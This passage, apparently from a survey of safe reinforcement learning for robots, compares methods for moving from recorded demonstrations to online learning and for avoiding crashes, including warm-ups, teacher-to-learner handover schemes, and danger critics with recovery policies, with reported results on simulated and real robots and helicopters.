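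The formula holds for any training run by definition, so it predicts nothing by itself. The prediction comes from a rule for choosing a method:

- **Superior regime:** if the pretrained policy is clearly better than the recordings, preserve the policy. The designer can use a warm-up, or keep the restrictions from pretraining in place during online learning.
- **Inferior regime:** if the recordings are clearly better, keep training on them. The designer may even reset the networks to random weights, as RLPD in effect does.
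- **Comparable regime:** if the two are about equal, either choice should do about as well.

The rule accounts for the maze and the ball. In the maze, the recorded runs have an average score of 0.11 and a policy pretrained with Cal-QL scores 0.25, so the policy is worth preserving. For the ball, every recorded run succeeds, but the pretrained policy succeeds only 1% of the time.

Li and colleagues tested the rule in 63 settings: 21 combinations of task and dataset, each with three kinds of pretraining. They ran each setting with ten random seeds and compared the best policy-preserving method with the best data-preserving one.

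| Which approach did better | Superior: policy stronger | Comparable | Inferior: data stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving the policy | **24** | 2 | 1 |
| No clear difference | 6 | **2** | 3 |
| Preserving the data | 2 | 4 | **19** |

The prediction was correct in the 45 settings shown in bold. The result was the reverse of the prediction in three settings and one category off in the other 15. The rule did well when there was a clear difference to exploit, but it was right in only two of the eight comparable settings, where most of the gaps were small.

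The score also depends on what counts as "about equal", which the main test set at a margin of 0.05. With no margin, the rule was right 46 times and reversed five times, and with a margin of 0.1 it was right 37 times and reversed twice. Even so, average return was a better guide than the critic's values, which were right in 51% of settings and reversed in 30%.

The critics' errors suggest why the old data matter. When Li and colleagues dropped the recordings in a setting where the recorded behavior was stronger than the policy, the critic's error on the recordings rose above 1,000 and its values diverged. In a setting where the policy was stronger, the error peaked near 100 and the values did not diverge. Among the methods that kept the data, resetting the networks worked best in 13 of the 23 settings where the policy was weaker, perhaps because pretraining had reduced the networks' ability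 to adapt.

For a physical machine, the depth of the drop may matter more than the final score. These are the averages for the 32 superior settings, where 1 is roughly expert level:

| Online method | Worst drop in 50,000 steps | Worst drop in 500,000 steps | Gain over the prior in 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain online learning | −0.35 | −0.40 | 0.43 |
| Warm-up | −0.33 | −0.39 | 0.47 |
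| Pretraining restrictions kept | −0.16 | −0.20 | 0.32 |
| Old data kept | −0.29 | −0.38 | 0.42 |
| Old data and restrictions kept | −0.07 | −0.12 | 0.27 |
| Old data kept, networks reset | −0.62 | −0.62 | 0.40 |

The warm-up had the highest gain, but it barely reduced the worst drop. Keeping both the old data and the restrictions made the drop much smaller but also reduced the gain. A designer who must avoid a bad period would therefore choose the more restricted method, even though the warm-up ranks higher by final return. The results varied widely between settings, so these averages are a rough guide.

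Of the simulated comparisons here, this one comes closest to measuring danger because it includes the worst return during training, but it does not count damage. Li and colleagues evaluated the policy every 5,000 steps, so they would have missed a short collapse between evaluations, and a low return could mean that the robot was slow or that it was broken.

### Warm-up stages on real robots

Many recent robots use *vision-language-action models*, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models usually learn by copying demonstrations, so they start online learning with a competent policy but no critic. Two systems from 2026 add a stage between copying demonstrations and online learning.

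*FORCE* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) trains a robot in three stages. The first stage pretrains a critic on demonstrations with Cal-QL and adjusts the policy to it. In the second, a warm-up, the policy makes a few attempts, and the critic trains on these and the demonstrations, still with the Cal-QL penalty. The introduction places this warm-up before any change to the policy, but the method's equations also update the policy during it, with imitation limited to successful examples. In the last stage, the robot learns online without human help. The policy proposes several actions for a state and learns from those that the critic rates at or above their average, unless the action it took has a higher value.

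On six simulated tasks, FORCE reached an average success rate of 82.3% with the Octo model as its starting policy, compared with 71.1% for the best competing method and 45.2% for Cal-QL. Without the warm-up, performance fell as soon as online learning began. On the four tasks where Zhang and colleagues tested the warm-up's effect, the learner needed an average of 20,000 steps to reach 80% success without it and 13,500 with it.

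They also trained a real robot arm on six tasks, including inserting a USB plug, opening a drawer and wiping a board. The average success rate rose from 48.3% to 98.3%, and steps per attempt fell from 115 to 39. Zhang and colleagues attribute this reliability to the warm-up and write that it keeps exploration safe. However, they tested training without it only in simulation, and on the real arm they counted successes and steps but not collisions, excessive force or damage.

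Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Value as Memory*, use people in the warm-up. Their robot folds laundry, assembles cardboard boxes and builds a toy bus from magnetic blocks. Its policy also receives the critic's recent values, which help it recognise whether the task is progressing or stuck. Training has four stages:

1. The policy copies successful demonstrations, and the critic learns to estimate how far along each one is.
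2. In the warm-up, the robot attempts the task and a person takes over when it gets into trouble. Both networks then train on these attempts and the demonstrations.
3. The robot learns online in short rounds, with a person still ready to intervene.
4. It continues alone, with a reward only for completing the task.

The warm-up supplies some of the bad examples that a safe teacher leaves out. The program copies each recording up to the moment when the person took over and labels the copy as a failure with no reward. It also keeps the full recording, which may end in success after the person's correction. If a state has a value of 0.8 in the full recording and 0 in the shortened copy, and both count equally, its average value is 0.4. The critic therefore learns a lower value for the state without the robot having to complete the mistake.

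The warm-up took 100 attempts after 200 demonstrations for boxes, 50 after 90 for laundry, and 40 after 30 for the bus. Yu and colleagues compared the full system with a version that skipped the warm-up and had extra online rounds with human help to compensate.

| Task | Final success, with / without warm-up | Events needing recovery, with / without warm-up | Attempts reviewed per version |
|---|---|---|---|
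| Box assembly | 96.7% / 81.7% | 44 / 79 | 180 |
| Laundry folding | 88.9% / 60.6% | 44 / 66 | 45 |
| Magnetic bus | 76.7% / 50.0% | 15 / 33 | 40 |

The reviewers counted the events in the final, autonomous stage without knowing which version they were watching. With the warm-up, the robot had fewer events, and it recovered from a larger share of them on all three tasks. These counts give more information about behaviour during training than success rates do, but a dropped sleeve counts as much as a dangerous movement would. Yu and colleagues give no figures for damage, and the counts leave out the warm-up, when the robot was least competent and a person had to stand by to take over.

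## Handing control from the teacher to the learner

The person ready to take over from a robot eventually has to let it act alone. The designer must decide when that happens and how the robot then chooses its actions. The simplest rule is to stop all random exploration as soon as the initial values are set and always take the greedy action.

### Acting greedily on the starting values

With the correct table for the corridor, the learner never falls under this rule, whereas ε-greedy exploration leaves a 22% risk of a fall on each pass.

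The rule fails when the teacher did not show the best action. Suppose the learner can take the teacher's route, which has a return of 6, a shortcut worth 9, or a step off the cliff worth −100. The teacher has shown only the route, so the table holds 6 for the route and 0 for the other two. The greedy learner takes the route, receives 6 and leaves the entry at 6. It never tries the shortcut, so it earns 3 less than it could on every pass. More experience does not help, because each pass teaches it only about the route.

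The designer can make the learner try the shortcut by raising the default value of the untried actions, but the cliff has the same default:

| Default for untried actions | What the greedy learner does (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|
| Below 6 | repeats the teacher's route and never falls |
| Between 6 and 9 | finds the shortcut, but falls first in half of all runs |
| 10 | finds the shortcut and falls once in every run |

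With a default of 7, the result depends on which untried action the learner takes first. If it takes the shortcut, that entry rises to 8 and the learner stays with it. With a default of 10, the shortcut's entry drops to 9.5 after one try, so the learner tests the cliff next. The fall scores 106 less than the teacher's route, and each pass along the shortcut scores 3 more, so the learner needs 36 passes to make up the loss, provided the robot survives.

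A low default is safe only while the teacher's route stays good. If a blockage lowers the route's return to −1, three passes bring its entry from 6 to just below 0, so the learner picks one of the two untried actions. Half the time, that action takes it off the cliff.

### When greedy choice is enough

Most of the theory on this question concerns *contextual bandits*, which are one-step problems. The learner sees a situation, picks an action and receives a reward, and its choice doesn't affect the next situation. A doctor choosing between two drugs for a series of unrelated patients faces this kind of problem.

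Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, show that variety among the patients can replace deliberate exploration. They describe each situation by a list of numbers X and assume that action i earns Xᵀβᵢ plus noise, where the learner has to estimate the coefficients βᵢ. After each round, the greedy learner refits the coefficients of the action it took. Their main condition, *covariate diversity*, requires a constant λ₀ > 0 such that, for every vector u,

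smallest eigenvalue of E[ XXᵀ · 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0} ] ≥ λ₀

Here u is the difference between the estimated coefficients of two actions, so the first action looks at least as good as the second when Xᵀu ≥ 0. The condition means that each action looks best in a varied set of situations, whatever the current estimates are. For example, if X is a single number that is equally often 1 and −1, an action that looks better at 1 must look worse at −1, so each action gets about half the rounds.

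The theorem covers problems with two actions, in which situations are drawn independently from one distribution. It assumes that the situations and coefficients are bounded and that near-ties between the actions are rare. Under these conditions, the greedy learner's regret over T rounds grows at most in proportion to log T, and earlier work had shown that no algorithm can achieve slower growth.

Greedy choice succeeds here because the varied situations make the learner try both actions. The condition fails if rewards include a constant term, because one action can then look worse in every situation and the learner stops trying it. Stepping off a cliff is bad in every cell, so the theorem does not help the learner avoid it.

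Bastani and colleagues prove under a weaker condition that, with more actions or without covariate diversity, the greedy learner still achieves logarithmic regret with some probability. Their lower bound on this probability is higher with more initial samples, fewer actions, less noise and larger gaps between good and bad actions. In the remaining cases, the learner may settle on a worse policy, and its regret grows with every round.

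They also propose Greedy-First for designers who don't know which case applies. It acts greedily for t₀ rounds, then keeps checking whether it has tried each action in varied enough situations. If the smallest eigenvalue of the summed XXᵀ for any action is below λ₀t/4 at round t, it switches to a method with forced exploration. The designer can instead discard the action that failed the check, which would be better if that action were dangerous, such as stepping off a cliff.

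Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, give an exact condition under which greedy choice succeeds. They start with a single situation and a finite list of possible reward functions, one of which is true. Each function has a single best action. The learner picks the function that best fits its data by least squares and takes that function's best action.

The result depends on whether the list contains a *decoy*, a function that gives the correct average reward for the action it ranks highest, even though another action is truly better. In the example above, a function that gives 6 for the route and 0 for the shortcut is a decoy if the shortcut is really worth 9. Repeating the route can't reveal the error, because the function is right about the route.

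- **If there is no decoy,** the greedy learner's regret grows at most logarithmically, whatever data it starts with.
- **If there is a decoy,** and the learner starts with exactly one noisy sample of each action, there is a positive probability that it takes the decoy's best action forever. Its expected regret then grows in proportion to time.

Prior knowledge can remove the decoy. If the designer knows that the route and the shortcut always have a combined value of 15, learning that the route is worth 6 reveals that the shortcut is worth 9. Slivkins and colleagues add that problems without a decoy are easy, because any algorithm that avoids clearly pointless actions also succeeds in them. The proof guarantees only that the failure has a positive probability, which may be tiny.

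The result extends to several situations, with one starting sample of each action in each situation. In the corridor, forty such samples would include ten falls. Another version covers episodes of several steps and uses a modified learner that adopts the most likely model of the environment. Its failure result requires several starting samples of every policy. The theorem assumes finite sets of policies, models and outcomes, and a limit on how much the probability of any outcome can differ between models.

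### How long the learner will be in use

A shortcut that saves 3 per pass is worth finding if the robot will make a thousand passes, but not if it will make only two. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) studies this trade-off for a learner that starts with recorded data and chooses repeatedly among K actions in a single situation. For each action, the learner calculates a range that probably contains the true average reward, and this range is wide when there is little data. An optimistic learner picks the action with the highest upper end, and a pessimistic learner picks the one with the highest lower end.

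One experiment had twenty actions. The recordings had 200 samples of each of the first ten, with an average reward of 0.5, and none of the other ten, nine of which were worth 0.25 and one 0.75. The pessimistic learner stayed with the recorded actions and earned about 0.5 per round. By the paper's formula, the optimistic learner needs about 36 tries to rule out each poor action, or more than 300 in total. It spent all of a 200-round run exploring and did worse than the pessimistic learner, but in a 2,000-round run it had time to benefit from the best action and did much better.

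Their algorithm, OTO, combines the two rules through an exploration budget:

1. Each pessimistic choice adds a fixed amount to the budget.
2. Each optimistic choice changes the budget by the difference between the lower end of that action's range and a safe benchmark based on the recordings.
3. The learner chooses optimistically while the budget is positive and pessimistically otherwise.

When the number of rounds is known, the budget includes credit for future pessimistic choices. In the experiments, OTO therefore began optimistically and switched to the pessimistic choice if the budget ran out. When the number of rounds is unknown, OTO assumes a short period and doubles it each time it ends, so exploration comes in bursts.

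Sentenac and colleagues prove that, with high probability, OTO's total reward never drops far below that of the recorded behaviour. The guarantee is loose in the 200-round example, where the recorded behaviour earns 0.5 per round and OTO is allowed to earn about 0.44 less. The budget also limits the total reward lost, not the size of any single loss. The theory assumes that average rewards lie between 0 and 1, a range that excludes a fall worth −100.

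The new task matters as well as the length of the period. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares optimistic and pessimistic policies that were pretrained on recorded data and then trained online for 100,000 more steps each. The optimistic policies could adapt better to new tasks, while the pessimistic ones could do better when the task was similar to those in the recorded data.

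### Shortening the teacher's turn

Smart and Kaelbling's robot changed from teacher to learner in a single switch. Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, divide each episode between the two instead. The teacher, which they call the guide-policy, plays the first h steps, and the learner plays the rest. Training works as follows:

1. The designer measures how many steps the guide needs on average to complete the task and uses this as the first value of h.
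2. In each episode, the guide acts for h steps. The learner then takes over until the episode ends and updates its policy from the experience.
3. A program regularly tests the guide and learner together and averages the latest results. When this average is close enough to the best average so far, it reduces h.
4. The process repeats until h reaches 0 and the learner acts alone.

In the corridor, the guide would first walk to the tenth cell and leave only the last step to the learner. A learner that moves at random gets from the first cell to the goal about once in 11,000 attempts, but from the tenth cell it succeeds 38% of the time. Once it has mastered the tenth cell, it starts from the ninth and only needs to reach the tenth, because it already knows how to get to the goal from there.

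The guide can be a program, a trained policy or a person. *Efficiently Initializing Reinforcement Learning With Prior Policies* (Uchendu and Xiao, 2022) requires only that the guide can choose actions from what it observes and does better than random exploration. The method needs no initial values from the guide. This avoids pairing a good policy with an untrained critic, which is one cause of the collapse at the start of online learning. However, a guide that stands still can make learning slower than with random exploration until its turns end.

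Uchendu and colleagues also explain why the guide helps in theory. In a task of H steps with two actions each, where only one sequence earns a reward, an ε-greedy learner that starts with zeros needs about 2ᴴ attempts on average, the same exponential growth as in the twenty-cell corridor. With a suitable guide, the number of attempts grows only polynomially with H. For S states, A actions and T episodes, the gap between the learned policy and the best one shrinks as

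C · H^(7/3) · (SA/T)^(1/3)

with ε-greedy exploration. Halving the gap therefore takes eight times as many episodes. A more elaborate exploration method, FALCON+, reduces this to four times.

The constant C measures the guide's coverage. At every step, the guide must reach each state at least 1/C times as often as the best policy does. If the best policy always passes through a state at a given step and the guide is there in only one episode out of ten, C is at least 10. The guide can choose the wrong action in all these states, because the learner will try the others. The condition can therefore hold when the best policy takes a one-step shortcut from a state on the guide's route, but it usually fails for longer shortcuts because the guide never visits the states along them.

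The proof covers a simplified version that learns one step at a time, starting from the last, and keeps the later steps fixed. The practical version updates all the steps after h together.

The experiments used simulated robots. In the maze and door tasks, the base method was IQL, which avoids estimating the values of unrecorded actions. In the grasping tasks, it was QT-Opt, a form of Q-learning for robot arms with cameras.

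| Task | Prior data | Base method alone | With a guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a medium maze | 10,000 steps | 0.0 | 16.6 |
| Same maze | 100,000 steps | 15.7 | 81.5 |
| Same maze | 1 million steps | 92.4 | 93.1 |
| Robotic hand opening a door | 100,000 steps | 50.2 | 28.5 |
| Arm grasping any object | 20 demonstrations | 0% | 91% |
| Arm grasping a chosen object | 20 demonstrations | 29% | 54% |

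The maze and door scores have a maximum of 100, and the grasping figures are success rates. The guide helped most when data was scarce, but it worsened the result in the door task.

Another version picked h at random in each episode. It learned more slowly at first on the grasping tasks but reached about the same final performance. Uchendu and colleagues conclude that reaching good states may matter more than the order in which the learner practises from them.

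All these results measure success and learning speed, but not damage. A random learner that starts in the tenth corridor cell still falls 62% of the time. The guide greatly reduces the attempts needed for a first success, but each reduction in h puts the learner in control of a new cell where it has not yet learned about the cliff.

### Comparing two proposals at each step

In *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Mirchandani and Sadigh (2023) describe a method in which control can switch between teacher and learner at every step. They first train a policy to copy a teacher's demonstrations and then keep it fixed. During online learning, this policy and the learner's own policy each propose an action, and the robot takes the one with the higher Q-value according to a slowly updated copy of the critic.

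The critic's training uses the same comparison. Its target for the latest action is

r + γ max[ Q(s′, teacher's action), Q(s′, learner's action) ]

Suppose the teacher's proposal in the next state has a value of 0.8 and the learner's has 0.3. With γ = 0.9 and no immediate reward, the target is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Using only the learner's proposal would give a target of 0.27. The critic can therefore assign a high value to a state before the learner's policy can choose a good action there. The method never trains the learner's policy to copy the teacher (*Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2026), so the designer does not have to choose how strongly the learner should imitate or when imitation should fade.

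When values are stored in a table, the comparison can exclude a good action forever, as happened with the shortcut under greedy choice. If the best action starts with a lower value than the teacher's, the robot never takes it, so the critic never corrects its value. Hu and colleagues therefore offer a softer version that picks between the two proposals by Boltzmann exploration. At the temperature they used, τ = 0.1, a learner's proposal with a value of 0 is still chosen about once in 400 choices against a teacher's proposal with a value of 0.6. They found the softer version better when the learner received exact positions, but unnecessary with camera images. They suggest that updates to an image network change many values at once, which can bring a neglected action back into use.

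They tested the method on two real robot arms. In the hardest task, hanging a cloth on a hook, the copied policy succeeded in 65% of test attempts and the full method in 85%, after 30 demonstrations and 30,000 steps of learning. The best competing reinforcement learning method reached 35%. When the robot had to lift a block that was only partly visible at first, the copied policy always failed, while the full method succeeded in 95% of attempts.

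The teacher has the least influence at the start, when the robot most needs it, because the untrained critic overrates some of the learner's actions. Hu and colleagues observed that the robot chose fewer of the teacher's actions at first, more once the critic had improved, and in most tasks fewer again as the learner overtook the teacher. Comparing the teacher's and learner's actions did not protect the arms during that first period, but a separate limit kept each gripper within or slightly beyond the range in the demonstrations. Crossing that limit ended the episode without a reward.

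### When to switch

The simplest way to time the handover is to use a fixed schedule, such as fading out the teacher's influence over a set number of steps. This requires no tests, but the schedule does not depend on what the learner has learned. Choosing h at random has the same flaw, so it gives an untrained learner long stretches of the corridor from the start of training. If its starting cell is equally likely to be any of the ten, a learner acting at random reaches the goal only 6% of the time, compared with 38% from the tenth cell. With a fading schedule, like the one for the hand-written maze rule, the danger is in places that the learner reaches late.

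Shortening the teacher's turn whenever test performance is good enough, as the standard version of Jump-Start RL does, concentrates the risk just after each reduction. The test can also miss rare accidents. A policy that crashes in 5% of attempts has a 36% chance of completing twenty test attempts without a crash. Jump-Start RL compares the latest average performance with the best so far, so a steady crash rate may not delay the next stage. A designer who cares about damage would need a separate limit on crashes and many more tests.

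Switching by familiarity lets the learner take over only where it has enough experience, so the risk is highest where the program mistakes a new situation for a familiar one. A safe teacher may visit a cell many times without showing what happens when the robot steps off its edge, so the program has to count each action separately, as DQInit does. When data is missing, DQInit keeps relying on the old value, while Greedy-First starts to explore. If an action might destroy the robot, exploring is unsafe, and relying on the old value is safe only if that value is low enough for the program to avoid the action.

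A handover can also be reversible. OTO returns to the pessimistic choice when its budget runs out, and Imitation Bootstrapped RL can return to the teacher's action at any step. The standard version of Jump-Start RL, however, only shortens the teacher's turn, so if the learner gets worse after a reduction, it keeps practising from the same point without more help.

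## Keeping the learner safe after the start

Once the learner has control, it can improve on its teacher only by doing things the teacher did not do. Those actions lead to states its initial knowledge doesn't cover. García and Fernández therefore argue that a good start cannot prevent later accidents by itself, and that the learner also needs a safeguard that stays in place while it explores.

### Hovering in the wind

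The helicopter has to stay as close as possible to a fixed point for ten minutes, or 6,000 control steps. At each step, the learner receives twelve numbers describing the helicopter's position and motion, and sets four controls. The reward becomes more negative as the helicopter moves away from that point. The helicopter crashes if it drifts more than 20 metres away, exceeds 5 metres per second along any axis, tilts more than 30 degrees or spins too fast. Wind changes how the helicopter responds to the controls, so a policy that flies well in one wind may fly badly in another.

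The Reinforcement Learning Competitions of 2008 and 2009 used this task and counted every episode towards the score, including those flown while the program was still learning. *Learning Autonomous Helicopter Flight with Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Martín H. and de Lope, 2009) describes a method its authors developed for the 2008 event. The method keeps a population of neural networks, each a policy. It tests them and makes new ones from the best by combining two networks (*crossover*) or changing a network's weights at random (*mutation*).

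With random networks, most early flights would end in a crash. Martín H. and de Lope put several teacher policies into the first population and allowed crossover and mutation to make only tiny changes, so each new policy flew much like one that had already proved safe. This greatly reduced crashes but did not eliminate them. Their entry crashed three times in 15,000 test episodes, which was enough to put it in fourth place. An updated version won in 2009. García and Fernández object that the teacher policies came from special training before the competition, which makes the approach hard to repeat for other tasks.

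Another team won in 2008 by evolving a policy for each of ten sample winds beforehand. In each test, its program tried all ten for one episode each and kept the best. In 2009 the wind also changed during flight, and policies evolved for one wind sometimes crashed in another. The team added a safeguard that switched to a fallback policy whenever the helicopter's position or motion left a narrow range. Its entry did best in the first 19 of the 20 test runs but crashed in the last and came second. The safeguard had detected the danger, but the fallback policy could not stabilise the helicopter because the team had optimised that policy for performance in still air. When the team replaced it with the baseline policy from the competition software, which hovered less accurately but was more robust, the helicopter did not crash in 300 further runs.

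### Calling the teacher back in unfamiliar states

García and Fernández's method, PI-SRL (policy improvement through safe reinforcement learning), also has a fallback, but it treats unfamiliar states as risky, a test the learner can apply without ever having crashed. It stores its policy as a *case base*, a list of states with an action and an estimated value for each. In each state it reaches, the learner finds the closest stored state by straight-line distance. If the distance is at most a threshold θ, the state is *known* and the learner can use the stored action; otherwise the state is *unknown*.

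In the first stage, the learner copies the teacher:

1. The case base starts empty, so every state is unknown and the teacher flies.
2. The program stores each state in which the teacher acts, together with the teacher's action.
3. As the list grows, the learner flies in known states and the teacher takes over in unknown ones, until the teacher hardly ever has to act.

The program sets θ to the average distance between consecutive states when the teacher flies. For the helicopter, θ was 0.3, and the case base held up to 49,735 cases.

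Sharing control during this stage was essential. When García and Fernández only recorded the teacher, they collected 600,000 cases from 100 episodes, but the resulting policy crashed continuously. Small copying errors took the helicopter into states the teacher had never visited. With shared control, the learner's errors lead to such states during training, and the teacher shows it how to recover.

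In the second stage, the learner tries to improve on the copy:

1. In a known state, it adds random noise to the stored action. The noise follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ.
2. In an unknown state, the teacher acts until the helicopter is back in a known one.
3. After each episode, the program updates the case base only if the total reward was within 5% of the best so far. This keeps bad episodes, including crashes, from damaging the policy.
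4. For each known state in a good episode, the program calculates r + γV(s′) − V(s). If the result is positive, the noisy action did better than expected and replaces the stored one. The unknown states become new cases with the teacher's actions.

The noise level σ controls the risk. Suppose a robot drives along a ledge, and its known area ends 30 cm from the drop. If it strays a little beyond the known area, the teacher brings it back, so it falls only if a single step carries it the whole 30 cm. If the noise moves it sideways with a standard deviation of 10 cm per step, a step from the border has about a 0.13% chance of taking it over the edge. Halving the noise reduces the chance to about one in a billion.

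In the corridor, the cliff is one step from every known cell, so the teacher would have no time to intervene. García and Fernández acknowledge that their method can't avoid all failures when the known states border error states.

### Crashes and rewards over 5,000 episodes

García and Fernández ran each method ten times for 5,000 episodes. Dividing the total rewards by the number of episodes allows a comparison with the teacher:

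| Policy or method | Average reward per episode | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the teacher | −85,130 | none |
| Teacher | −78,036 | none |
| PI-SRL, medium noise (σ = 0.0009) | about −36,000 | none |
| PI-SRL, high noise (σ = 0.009) | about −15,100 | some |
| Seeded evolution | about −14,300 | significantly more |

There were also no crashes with less noise or none. Raising σ to 0.09 caused more crashes without increasing the reward.

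García and Fernández describe the performance at low and medium noise as weak. But medium noise produced about two thirds as much improvement over the teacher as high noise did, with no crashes in 50,000 episodes. By the usual statistical rule, the true crash rate is therefore unlikely to be above about 1 in 17,000 episodes. An owner with only one helicopter might prefer medium noise. Seeded evolution reached a slightly higher reward than PI-SRL but crashed many more times. All of its crashes came early in learning, while PI-SRL's came later, so a designer cannot assume that PI-SRL is safe because its first few hundred flights went well.

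Better policies can also lie closer to danger. In a simulated parking task, the teacher took a long route around an obstacle. The learner found a shorter route on the other side, and its known area shifted to that route. At the noise level that earned the most reward, it hit something in about 79 of 500 attempts. In the helicopter task, by contrast, good hovering keeps the helicopter near the target and far from the crash limits.

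García and Fernández recommend starting with a very small σ and raising it until the policy is good enough or the damage is too great. This approach may find the limit only by exceeding it, which is acceptable in a simulator but not with a single real helicopter. They also found that setting σ = 0 is safe only if the environment stays the same. When they tripled the random error in the parking car's steering after the copying stage, the car still kept colliding at that setting.

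### Four starting policies

García and Fernández then varied the policy with which the helicopter's second stage began, always with high noise:

| Starting policy | Average reward at the start | Crashes at the start | Result of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal | −13,940 | none | about the same or slightly better |
| Safe copy of the teacher | −85,130 | none | near-optimal, with some crashes |
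| Poor | −91,724 | occasional | near-optimal, with more crashes |
| Very poor | −108,548 | in nearly every episode | better than at the start, but stuck in a local minimum |

A *local minimum* here is a policy that small changes don't improve, although much better policies exist. García and Fernández think the very poor start probably biased the learner towards such a minimum. The noise produces only actions close to the stored ones, so the learner may never reach good actions if its stored ones are far from them.

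The program ignored any episode that scored below about −14,637, which kept the near-optimal policy from deteriorating. With the very poor policy, the best episode so far was itself bad, so the same rule offered much less protection. Both weaker policies crashed most at the beginning, before learning moved them away from the crash limits.

Unlike the safe copy, the poor policy crashed, but its average reward was only 8% worse. A designer who compared starting policies by reward alone could easily overlook the difference in safety.

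### Learning to predict danger beforehand

PI-SRL treats unfamiliar states as dangerous and familiar ones as safe. A *danger critic* estimates how likely each action is to lead to an error state. García and Fernández compared PI-SRL with a method that learned such estimates during the task. On the helicopter task, the other method needed about 3,000 episodes, with many crashes, before it could avoid danger. In a business simulation, bankruptcies were too rare for it to learn the estimates at all. The designer can avoid this problem by training the critic beforehand on failures that do little harm.

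A danger critic learns in much the same way as an ordinary one:

D(s, a) = C(s) + [1 − C(s)] γ_D × expected D(s′, a′)

C(s) is 1 in an error state and 0 elsewhere, and a′ is the policy's next action. If a robot's current course will take it over a cliff in n steps, the danger D is γ_D^n. If the designer vetoes actions with a danger above 0.2, γ_D = 0.7 gives a warning only four steps before the fall, which is too late if the robot needs six steps to stop, while γ_D = 0.9 gives fifteen steps of warning. But if γ_D is too high, the estimates rise over such a wide area that the critic barely distinguishes safe states from unsafe ones.

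*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) introduced one of these methods, SQRL. The learner first practises where failure can be tolerated, such as in a simulator or on an easier version of the task. There it chooses actions whose estimated danger is just below a set limit, to learn where the boundary between safe and unsafe actions lies. On the real task, it samples several actions from its policy, discards those above the limit and picks from the rest. If all of them are above the limit, it takes the one with the lowest estimated danger.

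The critic has to estimate how dangerous each action is, assuming the learner obeys the veto afterward. If its data came from a reckless early policy, it would rate even safe actions as dangerous because reckless ones followed them.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL on three simulated tasks. An agent crossing a narrow bridge between two lava pits fell into the lava in about 1% of attempts while learning. A four-legged robot that had practised running at 0.3 metres per second fell about 5% of the time while learning to run at 0.4. Without the danger critic, it fell about three times as often. A robot hand that had to turn a cube dropped it less often with SQRL than with any competing method, but an unrestricted learner ended up better at the task. The designer can choose how much risk to allow. In the lava task, the agent took the long way round with a danger limit of 0.05 and crossed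 the bridge with a limit of 0.2.

### Replacing a dangerous action

A veto helps only if the policy proposes at least one safe action. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) adds a second policy whose only purpose is to reduce danger. When the ordinary policy proposes an action whose estimated danger is above the limit, this *recovery policy* acts instead. The recovery policy and the danger critic learn beforehand from recorded failures, which safe demonstrations leave out. In the navigation tasks, for example, the recordings showed the robot heading straight for the nearest obstacle.

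The learner also has to find out which of its proposed actions the recovery policy will replace. If it proposes driving forward and the recovery policy turns left instead, the program records the result as the outcome of driving forward. The learner therefore finds that proposing to drive forward brings no progress, and it stops doing so. Without this relabelling, the learner rarely completed the task.

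Thananjeyan and colleagues scored each method by dividing its number of successes plus one by its number of failures plus one. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method in six simulated tasks. On a real surgical robot, which had to reach a target without touching obstacles, it scored about three times as high, though each method had only three runs. The score doesn't show how many failures occurred. A robot with 99 successes and 4 failures scores 20, and so does one with 199 successes and 9 failures.

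The protection came mainly from pretraining. In a task that involved lifting one block without toppling the others, performance was much worse without pretraining, but only slightly worse when the critic and recovery policy stopped learning once the task began. The number of recordings mattered less, since 1,000 recorded steps worked well and performance dropped clearly only with fewer. In most tasks, when the robot did fail, the recovery policy was usually already in control, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy could not prevent the failure, as with the competition helicopter's fallback. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest using the critic's warning to call a person instead.

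Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, designed a critic to overestimate danger. Conservative Q-learning lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the data. Their method reverses the sign of that penalty, which raises the estimated danger of actions the policy is likely to choose and lowers that of actions already in the data. As a result, the critic rates unfamiliar actions as dangerous until there is evidence that they are safe.

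The limit on danger also depends on recent failures:

limit = (1 − γ) × (allowed failure rate − latest failure rate)

If the designer allows failures in 10% of episodes, the latest failure rate is 6% and γ is 0.99, the limit on an action's estimated danger is 0.0004. If the failure rate rises above 10%, the limit becomes negative, so no action passes and the learner takes the one with the lowest estimated danger.

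In five simulated robot tasks, Bharadhwaj and colleagues' method reduced failures by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods. It needs no pretraining, but they acknowledge that a learner that starts without recorded data must still fail a few times first.

### Recognising when it is too late to stop

More recent methods try to get more information about danger from recordings. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026) follows Recovery RL in using a danger critic and a pretrained recovery policy, and applies them to real robot arms. Its critic uses a *world model*, a network that predicts the results of actions, to estimate danger over a predicted sequence of future states, whereas Recovery RL's critic gives only a single number for the current state and action. The longer prediction could reveal a hazard earlier, but its accuracy depends on the world model.

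*Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses recordings to find the states from which a safe continuation is still possible. Suppose a robot is 2.5 metres from a cliff, moves 3 metres per step, and can reduce that distance by at most 1 metre with each step. Even if it brakes as hard as it can, it moves 2 metres in the next step and 1 metre in the step after that, which takes it over the edge. It is therefore already too late to stop, although the robot is still on the ground.

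The method finds such states by elimination. It starts with all non-failure states and repeatedly removes those for which the recordings support no action that avoids failure and leads to another state still in the set. In the example, the first pass removes the state half a metre from the edge, and the second removes the one 2.5 metres away. If actions always have the same effect, a recorded stretch without failure proves that failure can be avoided for at least that long from its first state. The recordings cannot prove that failure is unavoidable from a state, because there may be a safe action that nobody recorded.

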